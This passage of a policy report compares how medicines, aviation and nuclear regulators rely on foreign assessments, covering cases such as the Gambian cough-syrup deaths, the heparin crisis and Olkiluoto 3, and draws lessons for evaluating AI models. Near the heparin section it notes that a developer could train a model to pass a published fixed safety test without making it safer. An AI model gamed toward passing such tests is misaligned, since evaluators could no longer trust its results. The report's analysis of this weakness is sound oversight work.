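FDAnews' *UK's MHRA Will Cut Drug Review Staff by 20 Percent* (2021) reports that, even before the cuts took effect, the MHRA planned to rely on EU and American decisions about generic medicines. It already had a procedure for adopting EU approvals of new drugs, which it replaced on 1 January 2024 with a broader one, the International Recognition Procedure.

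A company can use the MHRA's International Recognition Procedure if a regulator on the MHRA's list has already approved its medicine. The list covers the authorities of the United States, the EU and its member states, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan and Singapore. The company submits the foreign regulator's assessment along with its own data. Route A is for straightforward medicines approved in the previous two years, and Route B is for older approvals and more complicated products, such as gene therapies. The MHRA relies on the foreign assessment but can still refuse approval.

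Published times for 2026 come from the MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026), which covers April to June, and from monthly data issued by the MHRA (2026):

| Type of application | Target (days) | Median, April–June | Median, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| New active substance, full national review | 210 | 162 | 86 |
| Established medicine, national review | 210 | 196 | 200 |
| Recognition, Route A | 60 | 57 | 60 |
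| Recognition, Route B | 110 | 104 | 109 |
| New clinical trial | 30 | 29 | 29 |

Recognition saves months in most cases. For applications other than new substances, the typical decision arrives just before the deadline, which leaves little slack for an agency that reports rising application volumes and is adding assessor posts to cope. The gap between the two medians for new substances probably means that few applications take this route, so one quick review can change the figure a lot.

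The bigger uncertainty is what the assessors do in those 60 days. That is far too short to repeat a full review, but long enough to read another regulator's report closely and consider whether its conclusions hold for British patients. Assessors need experience of full reviews to do this well, because someone who has never had to choose the questions will find it difficult to notice a missing one. EASA's approval of the 737 MAX in 2017 went wrong in much this way. The MHRA's monthly figures cover its speed, but not how often it refuses an application that a listed regulator has approved or adds a condition of its own. Those two figures would be much better evidence of its competence than its punctuality is.

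### How many drugs the MHRA still reviews itself

*The Impact of Brexit on Pharmaceutical Regulation and Approval in the UK* (Jallow, O'Neill and colleagues, presented in November 2026) counted the new active substances that four regulators approved from 2021 to 2024. The FDA approved 219, the EMA 127, Switzerland's Swissmedic 124 and the MHRA 99. Of the MHRA's approvals, 63% relied on an earlier EU decision and 10% on a decision by another foreign regulator.

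That leaves about 27 drugs in four years, or nearly seven a year, for which the MHRA did not rely on someone else's decision. Before Brexit, its assessors led or co-led about ten successful EMA applications a year. The older figure includes medicines that were not new substances, and the newer one may include reviews shared with other countries, but the two are close enough to suggest that the supply of demanding cases has shrunk without disappearing. The supply may be growing again, since the MHRA approved 39 new drugs in 2025–26 (Al-Faruque, 2026, *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report*), compared with about 25 a year in the earlier period, though the number it reviewed in full matters more than the total.

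Jallow and colleagues also measured approval lags, which averaged 1.6 months for the FDA, 5.3 for the EMA, 7.9 for the MHRA and 11.4 for Swissmedic. These must be delays behind the first regulator to approve a drug, because no agency reviews a new drug in 1.6 months. To isolate the effect of Brexit, the study used a difference-in-differences model, which compares how the British lag changed after Brexit with how the EMA's changed over the same period, 2016 to 2024. The coefficient was 0.76, evidently on a logarithmic scale, which means British approval times grew by 114% relative to the EMA's (e^0.76 ≈ 2.14).

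The estimate is good evidence that British patients now wait longer for a licence, but poor evidence that the MHRA became less competent. Before 2021 an EMA approval covered the UK automatically, so the two lags were the same for most new drugs, and any separate British step afterwards was bound to lengthen the UK's. The lag also depends on when companies choose to apply. The UK accounts for 2.4% of the world pharmaceutical market, and *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* describes early fears that this would make the country a low priority. The MHRA says new drug applications have held at "sustained levels", according to Pink Sheet's *New UK Drug Applications At ‘Sustained Levels’ Post-Brexit*, but the number of applications does not show whether companies are applying later. Swissmedic has the longest lag of the four, and few people would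 call it the least competent.

### How the EMA replaced its British assessors

The EMA had the opposite problem, too much work for the regulators that remained. The agency and its members moved more than 370 human and veterinary medicines to new rapporteurs and co-rapporteurs, according to EMA's *Redistribution of UK's portfolio of centrally authorised products*. EMA's *Operational preparedness for Brexit* describes the method. National regulators stated in a survey how much they could take on, and the EMA set a ceiling. Where it could, it gave a medicine to the existing co-rapporteur or to the regulator that had peer-reviewed the original application. It also considered expertise in the same class of drugs. If one company had several products with the same active ingredient, they all went to a single rapporteur.

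The method worked around the problem of tacit knowledge because two regulators had assessed each medicine from the start, so somebody outside Britain usually knew the file already. A regulator that relies on a single team or one outside contractor has no such backup.

The EMA's record since then shows no sign of a collapse. In 2021–24 it approved more new substances than the MHRA, with a shorter lag. It did so despite having also moved its headquarters from London to Amsterdam in 2019 and getting no extra posts in the EU's draft budget for 2020. Neither measure shows whether the new assessors spot as many problems as the British ones did. A weaker assessment might be discovered only years later, when a drug turns out to be less safe than its licence implied, and even then it would be hard to attribute to a change of rapporteur.

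Norway and Iceland are outside the EU, but they took over regulatory work on some of the medicines Britain had handled because they belong to the EMA's network and their regulators had spare capacity. Their own drug industries are tiny compared with Britain's. This is a more encouraging precedent for countries without frontier AI developers than anything in the joint tests of AI models so far. In a shared evaluation scheme, each member could lead the evaluation of certain models while a second member checked the work. A country could then gain experience with models that no domestic company makes.

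### Rebuilding aircraft certification at the CAA

The MHRA lost only one part of its work, whereas the CAA had done little design certification for most of two decades. EASA took over approval of nearly all British aircraft, engine and equipment designs after 2003, while the CAA continued to oversee airlines, pilots and maintenance firms. Britain still had one of the largest aerospace industries in Europe during those years, building Airbus wings and Rolls-Royce engines.

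When the government confirmed in 2020 that it would leave EASA at the end of the year, the CAA said it was ready to take over. Much of the industry doubted it, according to Aerospace Testing International's *UK Civil Aviation Authority ready to take over from EASA after Brexit* (2020). On 1 January 2021, EASA's approvals of British design companies lapsed and the CAA became responsible for overseeing those companies, according to EASA's *Design certificates and design organisation approvals*. The CAA says it has "re-established" its certification capability to meet Britain's duties under international aviation rules. This is the only part of the story that Brexit clearly caused. The pandemic made 2020 a bad year to recruit, but without Brexit the CAA would have had no reason to rebuild the team.

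The CAA's job advertisements give some idea of how the rebuilding went. One invited aerospace engineers with any relevant experience of cabin safety or environmental control systems to "develop into" certification specialists. In February 2025, four years after the handover, the CAA's *Design and Certification Specialist* described a team that was still expanding. It offered a pay supplement that would rise by £8,240 once the recruit had finished training and probation. The duties included working with EASA, the FAA and Brazil's ANAC. The CAA's *Principal Design and Certification Specialist (Oversight)* adds work on drones and space flight.

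The CAA seems to have had to train many of its own specialists, presumably because anyone who wanted a career certifying European aircraft after 2003 had good reason to work for EASA in Cologne. Job advertisements do not show how many people the CAA hired, how many came from EASA, or how good they are now.

European acceptance of the CAA's work is a better test, and Britain accepts EASA's approvals more widely than EASA accepts Britain's. Each side automatically accepts the other's minor design changes and repairs. Britain also accepts EASA's approvals of standard equipment, and of larger changes that are not "significant", without issuing another certificate (EASA, 2021). EASA's *What UK CAA approved design changes will be subject to technical validation* (2021) lists British approvals of new types, major changes and equipment as needing EASA's own technical validation, although the two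 agencies can agree to streamline it. A new British aircraft, such as the electric VX4 that Vertical Aerospace has been developing in Bristol, needs a CAA certificate and then a European one before it can fly for an airline in France.

The law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) suggested that automatic acceptance might widen once the CAA had demonstrated its new capability. The EU's doubts were evidently about the regulator, because designs that EASA had approved by 31 December 2020 remained valid on both sides. A British company could thus find that a modification approved in December was valid across Europe, while a similar one by the same engineers approved in January was not. However, the terms were part of a trade deal, and the EU had commercial reasons to make British approvals worth less, so the terms are evidence of distrust but do not prove that the CAA deserved it.

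Before Brexit, Rolls-Royce moved the certificates for its large Trent engines to its German subsidiary, which kept them under EASA. The CAA therefore did not regain responsibility for the most demanding British designs when it took back the rest, and it lost what would have been its best opportunity to practise.

After seventeen years beside a strong aircraft industry, the CAA was not able to certify the industry's designs. This is partly trivial, since an agency that gives up a job stops employing people to do it, but it does rule out the idea that officials pick up this competence merely by being near the companies. The industry gave the CAA a pool of engineers to recruit, which a country without aircraft makers would have struggled to find. Those engineers still needed years of certification work before the CAA could call them specialists, and they can get that work only if manufacturers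 keep bringing their designs to Britain.

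## Medicines regulators whose drugs are made abroad

The MHRA and the CAA lost work, but Britain still had assessors and engineers to hire. Many countries' medicines agencies have never had enough of either. Most of the drugs they oversee come from abroad. A small agency cannot read a full file of trial results and factory records for each one, so these agencies have used other bodies' assessments for decades. The results range from Ghana's approval of a malaria vaccine before any other country to the deaths of 70 children in The Gambia.

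### Using someone else's assessment

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines, vaccines and diagnostic tests through a programme called prequalification. WHO experts review the manufacturer's data, and inspectors check the factory. Aid funds and UN agencies use the results to decide what to buy, and national regulators can use them to decide what to allow. By the end of 2025, nearly 1,750 products had prequalification or an emergency listing, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). WHO carried out 186 inspections that year, 135 of them on site.

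Through the Collaborative Registration Procedure, which began in 2013, WHO shares its assessments with national agencies, which make their own decisions. Sixty-nine national agencies take part for medicines and vaccines, and a parallel scheme lets agencies use the assessments of strict national regulators. In November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. That is enough time to read the reports and check that the application matches them, but not to assess the drug again. Relying on the reports is sensible for a country with many HIV infections and few assessors.

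Agencies used to look for approval by a "stringent regulatory authority", a label that depended largely on a regulator's ties to an international body that harmonises drug requirements. WHO is replacing it with "WHO-Listed Authority", which a regulator earns through an evaluation of its performance. By the end of 2025, 41 authorities in 38 countries had this status, including Indonesia as well as the United States and Britain.

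Prequalification also gives foreign assessors casework. Ten people from a pool of African assessors worked on WHO's prequalification reviews in 2025, and WHO spent more than 40% of its investment in training regulators on on-the-job learning, such as coached audits and joint inspections. The assessors gained practice on products from other countries without leaving the public sector, whereas the pessimist expects regulators to have fewer chances to learn this way when manufacturers are abroad. The AI testing network has no training program as developed as this.

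Medicines regulators that rely on WHO are also exposed to cuts by its donors. After aid cuts in 2025, the WHO department lost 35 experienced people, which its director called a "considerable loss of knowledge". An agency that uses WHO's work to save money may have nobody to take over if WHO does less of it.

### The four maturity levels

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool assesses a country's regulatory system against about 300 indicators in nine categories, according to the Gates Foundation, which supported its development. The categories include licensing, inspection, laboratory testing and market surveillance. The result is a maturity level:

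- **Level 1:** some elements of a regulatory system exist.
- **Level 2:** the system is evolving and performs some of the essential functions.
- **Level 3:** the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated.
- **Level 4:** the system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving.

At the end of 2025, WHO's formal benchmarking placed the medicines regulators of 19 countries at level 3 or 4. WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* reports that Mozambique joined them in August 2026, bringing the total to at least 20 if none has dropped out. This count leaves out most rich countries, whose regulators WHO evaluates by other routes. WHO's broader count, which adds full and transitional WHO-Listed Authorities, was 62 before Mozambique joined, so about a third of WHO's members have a regulator at least at level 3 or its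 equivalent.

The levels are more useful than a count of laws because assessors check whether an agency performs its functions. But WHO awards the levels separately for medicines and vaccines, and each one describes the system as a whole, so a level 3 agency can still make a bad decision about a particular drug.

National regulatory functions also develop at different speeds. According to WHO Africa's *Progress Report Regional Strategy of Medical Products* (2025), up to 46 of the region's countries (98%) could assess the quality of medical products before authorising them, but only 25 regularly carried out market surveillance of all medical products. Many agencies can therefore assess an application without knowing whether the products on sale match it.

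### The Gambian poisonings

On 14 June 2022 a shipment of medicines from India reached The Gambia, a West African country of more than two million people. It left the port a week later, and the first child died six days after that, according to Malagen's *AKI Tragedy Exposed*. Doctors at the main hospital in Banjul saw more and more small children with kidney failure. The health ministry learned of the increase on 26 July.

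In *MoH's statement at launch of AKI presidential taskforce report*, Samateh (2023), then health minister, says that officials first had to consider infections, dehydration and malaria, all of which can damage the kidneys. The Gambia had no medicines laboratory of its own, so WHO's country office helped send patients' samples and their medicines to laboratories in Senegal, Ghana, France and Switzerland.

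Meanwhile, doctors had noticed that children got worse after taking certain syrups. The ministry banned paracetamol syrup on 7 September and promethazine syrup, an antihistamine, on 10 September, despite complaints that it had no conclusive evidence. It deserves credit for acting early, but its guess was only partly right. The laboratories found toxic amounts of diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in promethazine solution and in three cough and cold syrups that neither ban named. The Gambian agency then recalled every product from the manufacturer, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. By the time WHO issued a worldwide alert on 5 October, it was linking the syrups to 66 deaths, Chemistry World reported. The final toll was 70.

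The two chemicals are industrial solvents used in products such as antifreeze. Unscrupulous or careless suppliers have put diethylene glycol in medicines in place of glycerine or propylene glycol, which are safe. The danger has been known since at least 1937, when diethylene glycol in a medicine killed about a hundred Americans and led Congress to require safety evidence for new drugs. A competent chemist can detect diethylene glycol with ordinary laboratory equipment. This case involved almost none of the tacit knowledge that makes frontier AI hard to regulate.

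### What the Gambian agency could have checked

The Medicines Control Agency had the legal power to stop the syrups. Gambian rules required importers to register every medicine before bringing it in, with evidence of its safety and efficacy. A presidential task force found that nobody had registered the four syrups. The Wire's *Sue Indian Govt, Maiden Pharma, Importer in Cough Syrups Case* explains that the agency had been letting importers "list" products instead. Listing recorded basic details of the product and supplier, which would help with a recall but did not show whether the medicine was safe.

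The importer, Atlantic Pharmaceuticals, told the task force that it had visited Maiden's factory once and otherwise relied on a certificate of good manufacturing practice from the Indian regulator. It had not looked into Maiden's record, although two Indian states, Gujarat and Kerala, had publicly flagged substandard products from the company years earlier.

Gambian law also required a pharmacist to supervise the importer. The supervising pharmacist admitted approving the four syrups without a background check on Maiden. He also worked for the Medicines Control Agency, which the law permitted if he declared it. This conflict of interest is plainer than any the reviewers found at the FAA, and it occurred in a country with almost no drug industry to capture its regulator. Importers can also have an interest in influencing the regulator, and in a country with few pharmacists, the agency and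 the companies may have to employ the same people.

Registration alone might not have saved the children. A manufacturer can submit good documents and then ship a bad batch, and only testing the shipment would have caught it. The law had provided for a national laboratory years before, but the health ministry had never built it. In Bach and Newman's terms, the agency had very little expertise and did not use its sanctioning authority.

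### Who was supposed to control the exports

India's authorities were best placed to inspect Maiden. After the deaths, Indian inspectors found that the company could not produce log books for the equipment it had used to make and test the syrups, and they ordered it to stop production. A certificate of good manufacturing practice is supposed to mean that a factory keeps such records.

The Indian government nevertheless rejected the Gambian findings. A government-appointed expert committee cleared Maiden, but the government did not publish the committee's report and WHO did not accept it. The health minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, questioned the laboratory results because only 4 of 23 samples had failed, arguing that if one unit in a batch fails, they all should. The Wire points out that the 23 samples were different medicines. Maiden has consistently denied wrongdoing.

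The evidence against the syrups is strong. An international expert panel found that the children's symptoms matched earlier poisonings, and new cases fell sharply once the agency withdrew the products. India is one of the world's largest exporters of cheap medicines, so its government had a reason to defend its manufacturers. The Gambian task force had no such reason and recommended legal action against the company and the Indian government, which supports the argument that regulators are less prone to capture when the companies they regulate are foreign.

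In June 2023 India began requiring government-approved laboratories to test cough syrups before export. This protects importers better than a factory certificate, but it did nothing for Indian patients. Chiang Rai Times' *Toxic Cough Syrup Has Now Killed 20 Children in India* (2025) reports a similar disaster in Madhya Pradesh, which Indian regulators had failed to prevent despite having full legal power over the factories.

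### The product on the dock and the product in the file

An agency can safely rely on another regulator only if the imported product is the one that regulator judged. The Gambian importer relied on a judgement that covered a factory but not the four syrups or the batches in the shipment. Even a perfect foreign assessment of each syrup would have been useless unless someone had checked the bottles against it.

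Checking that a medicine matches its file requires much less expertise than assessing the medicine. An agency that could not run a trial of a cough medicine can measure what is in the bottle, trace the batch to the factory named in the file, and keep out a product that does not match. Relying on another regulator's assessment therefore reduces an agency's need for assessors, but it still needs its own chemists and inspectors.

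The same condition would apply to a small country relying on AISI's evaluation of an AI model. For an open-weight model, the country could compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the file AISI tested. It could not do this for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the developer might have changed the safeguards or replaced the model since the test. Anthropic, for example, had moved on to Mythos 5.1 while ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The country would need a binding statement from the developer about which version it was serving, or its own tests to detect a change in behaviour.

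### The Gambia since 2022

The government dismissed the agency's executive director and his deputy and permanently revoked the importer's licence. The agency ordered importers to register all their products and began to expand its testing of medicines before and after shipment. Touray (2026) reports in *Gambia: MCA Reports 121 Medical Products Failed Quality Tests in 2024* that the agency tested 281 products after shipment in 2024. Fifty-five of the 247 products from India failed, as did 4 of the 27 from Ghana. None of the 7 from Pakistan failed.

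The agency's totals are inconsistent, but the failure rate was about a fifth according to the figures by country. That is alarming, although a failed test may mean that a drug contained too little active ingredient rather than poison, and the products tested may not have been typical of all imports. It also shows the kind of failures the country had been missing when it hardly tested anything.

The agency has made less progress in learning about harm to patients. It received 26 reports of adverse events in 2024, including 11 after vaccinations. A country of that size must have had many more, so a cluster of poisonings might again go unnoticed until the children reach the same hospital.

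President Adama Barrow opened a national food and drug laboratory in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Gambia: Aki Outbreak Exposes Serious Weaknesses* (2026). That was almost four years after the first deaths, even though the World Bank had been helping to pay for the laboratory. It removes the most obvious gap, provided the government keeps it staffed and supplied.

It is harder to establish whether the agency has carried out the inquiry's other recommendations. allAfrica's *Gambia: MCA Claims It Was Not Served Aki Report* (2026) reports that state auditors could not check because the agency did not give them the investigation report. The agency replied that it had never received one. The health ministry had published the task force's report and two others in July 2023, so either the auditors wanted a different document or the agency had not obtained a published report on its own failure.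 The families' case in the Gambian High Court was close to judgment at the end of July 2026, according to The Point's *Court sets date for final brief adoption in AKI case* (2026).

### Ghana and the R21 malaria vaccine

Like The Gambia's agency, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority has worked mostly on products developed in other countries. Ghana has companies that make generic medicines, but few that develop new ones. By March 2022 its regulator was already at level 3. In Africa, only Tanzania's regulator had also reached that level before Egypt's and Nigeria's did.

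In April 2023 Ghana became the first country to approve R21, a malaria vaccine that the University of Oxford designed and the Serum Institute of India manufactured. Ghana had no WHO decision to rely on, because WHO did not recommend the vaccine until October or prequalify it until December. No strict foreign regulator had approved R21 either.

The published evidence at the time came mainly from a trial of 450 young children in Burkina Faso. Over a year, the vaccine reduced malaria by 77% in the group that received the higher dose of adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. A trial of this size can give a good estimate of efficacy against a common disease, but it can easily miss a rare side effect. The Ghanaian regulator also examined unpublished data from a larger trial of about 4,800 children in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali and Tanzania. The results published later showed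 first-year efficacy of 75% at sites with seasonal malaria and 68% at sites where it spreads all year. Ghana approved the vaccine for children aged 5 to 36 months, the age group in the larger trial.

The later results and WHO's agreement suggest that Ghana made the right decision, though a good outcome isn't enough to show how thorough the review was. The regulator may also have felt pressure to act quickly on a disease that kills many Ghanaian children. But it had relevant experience. Ghanaian hospitals had taken part in the main trial of an earlier malaria vaccine, RTS,S, and the country had been giving that vaccine to children in a pilot programme since 2019. Its officials had therefore dealt with the same disease, the same age group and a similar product, without a domestic vaccine developer.

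Clinical trials give regulators casework even when the drug's developer is based abroad. A company that wants to test a malaria vaccine has to go where there is malaria, and the local regulator can make it share its data and answer questions before the trial starts. Countries without AI developers rarely have similar leverage over AI companies, which can test a model anywhere. Their closest equivalent may be knowledge of local languages and conditions, as in the network's tests in Kiswahili.

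Regulatory competence may also come before an industry. The World Bank's *Africa* (2026) reports that Ethiopia reached level 3 in 2025 and now makes more than 40% of its medicine supply. This is not strong evidence that better regulation caused the growth, because the source is a press release from an institution that funds such projects. Still, exporters need a home regulator that foreign buyers trust, so a government could reasonably build the regulator first.

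This kind of capacity is fairly inexpensive. A coalition of donors and agencies coordinated by WHO has invested more than $125 million in regulation across 38 countries, or about $3.3 million per country, not counting the countries' own spending. AISI's annual budget of £66 million would cover a large part of such an investment.

### Heparin and the FDA's inspections abroad

The American Food and Drug Administration has thousands of scientists and regulates the world's largest drug market, but it too depends on factories abroad. By 2019, 72% of the plants making active ingredients for American medicines were overseas. These ingredients give medicines their medical effect, and companies that sell finished drugs often buy them from suppliers.

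In early 2008, American hospitals reported sudden allergic reactions and dangerous falls in blood pressure among patients who had received heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. Baxter, which sold much of the drug, recalled its product. The FDA received reports of about 80 deaths but could not establish how many the drug had caused. The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, that the FDA had never inspected. Its staff had confused the plant with one that had a similar name and approved the supplier based on an inspection of that other plant.

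Although the FDA had far more money and expertise than the Gambian importer, it made a similar mistake by relying on an assessment that did not apply to the goods. China's drug regulator had not inspected the plant either, because the company had registered as a chemical producer, not a drug manufacturer.

The contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, was harder to find than the solvents in the Gambian syrups because it resembled heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests. It is a modified form of a cheap substance from animal cartilage, and someone in the supply chain had probably added it to save money. The FDA and university chemists identified it within weeks using more sensitive methods, and the FDA published the new tests so that regulators and manufacturers elsewhere could screen their stocks. Several other countries then found contaminated heparin too.

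The FDA's scientific expertise limited the damage once patients fell ill, but it did not prevent the contamination. A routine check gives weak protection against someone who knows what it measures, and AI regulators have the same problem if they publish a fixed safety test, because a developer can train a model to pass it without making the model safer.

GAO has criticised the FDA's foreign inspections since before the heparin crisis. In 2008 it calculated that the FDA was inspecting about 8% of foreign drug plants a year and would need more than 13 years to inspect each one once. The FDA was inspecting domestic plants about every three years. The agency later opened offices in China and India, and Congress let it collect fees from generic drug makers. The share of foreign plants that it might never have inspected fell from almost two-thirds in 2010 to about a third by 2016.

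The quality of the visits was also a problem. GAO reported in 2019 that the FDA usually gave foreign plants notice of inspections, sometimes as much as 12 weeks, while most American plants got none. Notice makes it easier to arrange visas and ensure the right staff are present, but it also gives a bad factory time to clean up its records. Inspectors also sometimes had to use translators provided by the company.

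The pandemic then stopped most foreign inspections. In 2024 GAO found that the FDA had carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in the 2023 financial year than in 2019, and that 16% of its inspector posts were vacant. New inspectors need long training before they can lead a visit to a foreign plant, so hiring does not restore the numbers quickly. Experienced inspectors leave because of the long trips and better pay elsewhere. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad, which would address one of GAO's main complaints but add to the work of an understaffed team.

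Relying on other regulators has reduced part of the inspection work. Since 2019 the FDA has been able to use inspections by every EU country's authorities of factories on their own territory, after the two sides revived the part of their 1998 mutual recognition agreement that covered the manufacture of medicines. This lets the FDA send more of its own inspectors to China and India. The arrangement took more than twenty years to complete, partly because the FDA insisted on evaluating each European inspectorate separately before accepting its reports.

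## Finland and the United Arab Emirates: licensing imported nuclear reactors

Finland has imported every power reactor it runs, and its regulator has been assessing foreign designs since the 1970s. This makes Finland a better test than the Boeing case of whether a regulator can build deep expertise without a domestic manufacturer. The United Arab Emirates created its nuclear regulator only in 2009, allowed construction of two South Korean reactors in 2012, and had licensed four to operate by the end of 2023. It hired experienced foreigners and trained its own citizens alongside them, whereas Finland had developed its experts over decades.

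### STUK and VTT

Finland's five reactors provide about a third of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. The two at Loviisa are Soviet, the two older ones at Olkiluoto are Swedish, and Olkiluoto 3 came from a consortium of France's Areva and Germany's Siemens. Finland set safety conditions from the start. It agreed to buy the Soviet reactors only if they had a Western-style containment building, the thick shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, which the Soviet design lacked.

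Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) inspects the plants and advises the government, which issues the licences. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 (available in English on Finlex), the government must ask for STUK's opinion and observe its safety proposals when setting licence terms. If the state cancels a licence, it normally compensates the owner for construction costs, but it owes nothing if the plant cannot meet the safety requirements. STUK can therefore object to an expensive reactor on safety grounds without leaving taxpayers to compensate the owner.

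VTT, the state-owned technical research centre, runs its own safety analyses for STUK, which can compare them with a vendor's calculations. The AI Office would be in a similar position if it could call on AISI. VTT's independence is limited because its spin-off Steady Energy is developing a small heating reactor that STUK would have to license. Finland has few nuclear engineers, so it is hard to keep the designers, the researchers and the regulator's advisers entirely separate.

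### The research levy

In 2003 Finland added a chapter to the Act called "Ensuring availability of expertise". It requires plant owners to pay for research so that, if an unforeseen safety question arises, the authorities have "adequate and comprehensive nuclear engineering expertise" to analyse it without delay. Companies must start paying before their reactors run, even if they have only a construction licence or the government's decision in principle to allow the plant.

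*Laki ydinenergialain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2021) broadened the purpose from 2023, to ensure that both the authorities and the plant operators have enough expertise. The Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, kept this purpose when it passed a new Nuclear Energy Act in June 2026. The Act should take effect on 1 January 2027, and the new rates are in *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (Eduskunta, 2026). The table applies each set of rates to a company with one reactor, whose heat output is measured in thermal megawatts (MW). It leaves out a further charge based on the cost of managing the company's nuclear waste.

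| Period | Annual rate | Reactor of 4,000 MW | Reactor of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | €570 per MW | €2.28 million | €57,000 |
| 2021–2025 | €390 per MW | €1.56 million | €39,000 |
| 2026 | €320,000 plus €285 per MW | €1.46 million | €348,500 |
| New Act, technology in general use in Finland | €480 per MW up to €270,000, plus €240 per MW | €1.23 million | €72,000 |
| New Act, other technology | €480 per MW up to €270,000, plus €480 per MW | €2.19 million | €96,000 |

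The higher rate for unfamiliar technology is a good idea, because STUK and VTT have more to learn about a new kind of reactor than about another copy of an old one. But the new Act removes the flat fee, so the owner of a small, novel reactor will pay much less than it would in 2026, even though STUK may need almost as much new knowledge to license that reactor as to license a large one.

The money has paid for a series of research programmes. SAFIR2022, on plant safety, and KYT2022, on nuclear waste, had more than €50 million between them from 2019 to 2022, according to VTT's *Finnish nuclear safety research is renewed*. Their successor, SAFER2028, runs from 2023 to 2028 and receives about €7.5 million a year from the levy, according to *SMRSiMa* (Naumer, Keto and colleagues, 2024). Contributions from the research organisations bring the total to more than €10 million a year. The programme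 involves more than 150 researchers from nearly ten universities, institutes and companies, according to VTT's *New national research programme supports safe use of nuclear energy in Finland*. VTT administers the programme, and a deputy director of STUK chairs its management team.

An international team, Dubois, Ek and colleagues (2022), reviewed the earlier programmes for the Finnish economy ministry. They found the scientific output remarkable for the modest funding, and thought the main benefit was a supply of new people with the expertise to regulate nuclear power and waste. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict this. However, the team described it as a perceived benefit, and a count of the researchers who later worked for STUK would be firmer evidence.

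The rules also limit the industry's influence over the research it pays for. The state's nuclear waste fund collects the money and awards the grants, and it must ask STUK's opinion first. It cannot support projects directly linked to supervision or to a licence application, so the levy pays for general expertise rather than STUK's casework. However, the fund returns unspent money to the companies, which gives them a reason to argue for less research, and under the new Act it must also ask the companies' opinion before it awards grants.

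### What STUK found at Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3 was the first EPR, a new type of reactor, to start construction. The Finnish utility TVO ordered it for a fixed price of €3 billion. Construction began in 2005, and TVO expected electricity in 2009, but regular production did not begin until April 2023.

The first serious problem was with the concrete slab under the reactor building. Several organisations had specified and tested the mixture, and STUK had followed the process closely. But workers changed the mixture during the pour to keep the pumps from clogging and the concrete from drying out. Routamo (2023), in *STUK’s views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases*, reports that TVO and STUK learned of the change months later, when the test results arrived. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, there was no doubt that the slab met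 the required standards. The investigation still stopped work for eight weeks, and the builders had to add another layer of concrete.

The second problem was a manufacturing fault in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The manufacturer had to recast four of its five large steel forgings because they had cooled badly after a propeller that should have circulated water in a cooling pond stopped working. Areva, which designed the reactor, missed the fault, as did TVO and the Finnish regulator, STUK, although all three had surveyed the factory.

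World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto pipe welding 'deficient', says regulator* reports that STUK later found that workers had not followed the instructions for welding pipes, and that supervision of the welding was also at fault. By 2008 STUK had concluded that the consortium had "not fully complied with expectations concerning a good safety culture", as KHL's *Further reactor delays* (2008) reports. When it investigated the subcontractors, STUK also found no shared understanding of how people should work on a nuclear site, including the duty to report deviations promptly. For this work, STUK needed inspectors who knew what good construction looks like and treated an unreported change as serious even when the concrete turned out to be sound, but it did not need inside knowledge of the EPR's design.

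The control systems were a much harder technical problem. A reactor has one set of systems for normal operation and another that shuts it down safely if something goes wrong. If the two are closely connected, a single fault can disable both. STUK's director general complained to Areva in December 2008 about slow progress on the design. In November 2009 the Finnish, French and British regulators jointly stated that the EPR's systems were too interconnected and asked for changes. The consortium added a hard-wired backup that does not depend on the main computers, and STUK approved the overall design in 2014.

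This is the strongest evidence of STUK's competence, because the fault was in the design itself. The regulator in France, which had built dozens of reactors, reached the same conclusion about a French product.

Tests before fuel loading also showed that the surge line, the pipe between the pressuriser and the main cooling circuit, vibrated too much. Routamo writes that the finding led to modifications at every EPR, and that STUK shared what it knew with other regulators and followed their investigations. STUK also acted on findings from abroad. When engineers found anomalies in the steel of the reactor vessel head at Flamanville, the EPR in France, STUK asked TVO to prove that its own vessel was sound. Nuclear Engineering International reports that STUK accepted the proof after TVO supplied further information.

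### How much of the delay was due to regulation

Olkiluoto 3 was about 14 years late. TVO and the suppliers blamed each other and went to arbitration. The suppliers agreed to pay TVO €450 million in a 2018 settlement. According to TVO, the arbitrators had already rejected most of the suppliers' arguments about licensing and design documents.

Routamo gives three main causes. Nobody had built an EPR before, Europe had lost experienced engineers and factories during a long gap in reactor construction, and the builders started before they had finished the design. Routamo works for STUK, so one would expect him to look for causes elsewhere, but an opponent of the project made the third point at the time. Greenpeace's *Finland Review of the Finnish Radiation & Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) Assessment* (2005), a critique by the consultants Large & Associates, noted that the design was not final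 and questioned whether the construction permit was premature. If it was, STUK was too lenient at the beginning, and a stricter decision in 2005 might have shortened the project.

The investigation of the concrete delayed work by eight weeks. Recasting the forgings and correcting the welds took longer, but that work fixed suppliers' mistakes that no competent regulator would have let pass. Debris in the turbine system and cracks in the feedwater pumps, neither of which had much to do with STUK, caused most of the delay late in the project, during 2022 and early 2023.

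Regulation of the control systems, the remaining issue, caused at most about four and a half years of delay, or a third of the total. That figure counts all the time between the joint statement of 2009 and the approval of 2014, although other work was also late in those years and the consortium was slow to produce an acceptable design. The French and British regulators also wanted changes, so the demand was not peculiar to Finland.

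Construction times in other countries also suggest that industrial experience matters more than the regulator's distance from the designer. Flamanville 3 was built in France, the EPR's home country, under a regulator that had known the designers for decades, yet it took 17 years from the start of construction to its connection to the grid in December 2024. The first EPR at Taishan in China took nine years.

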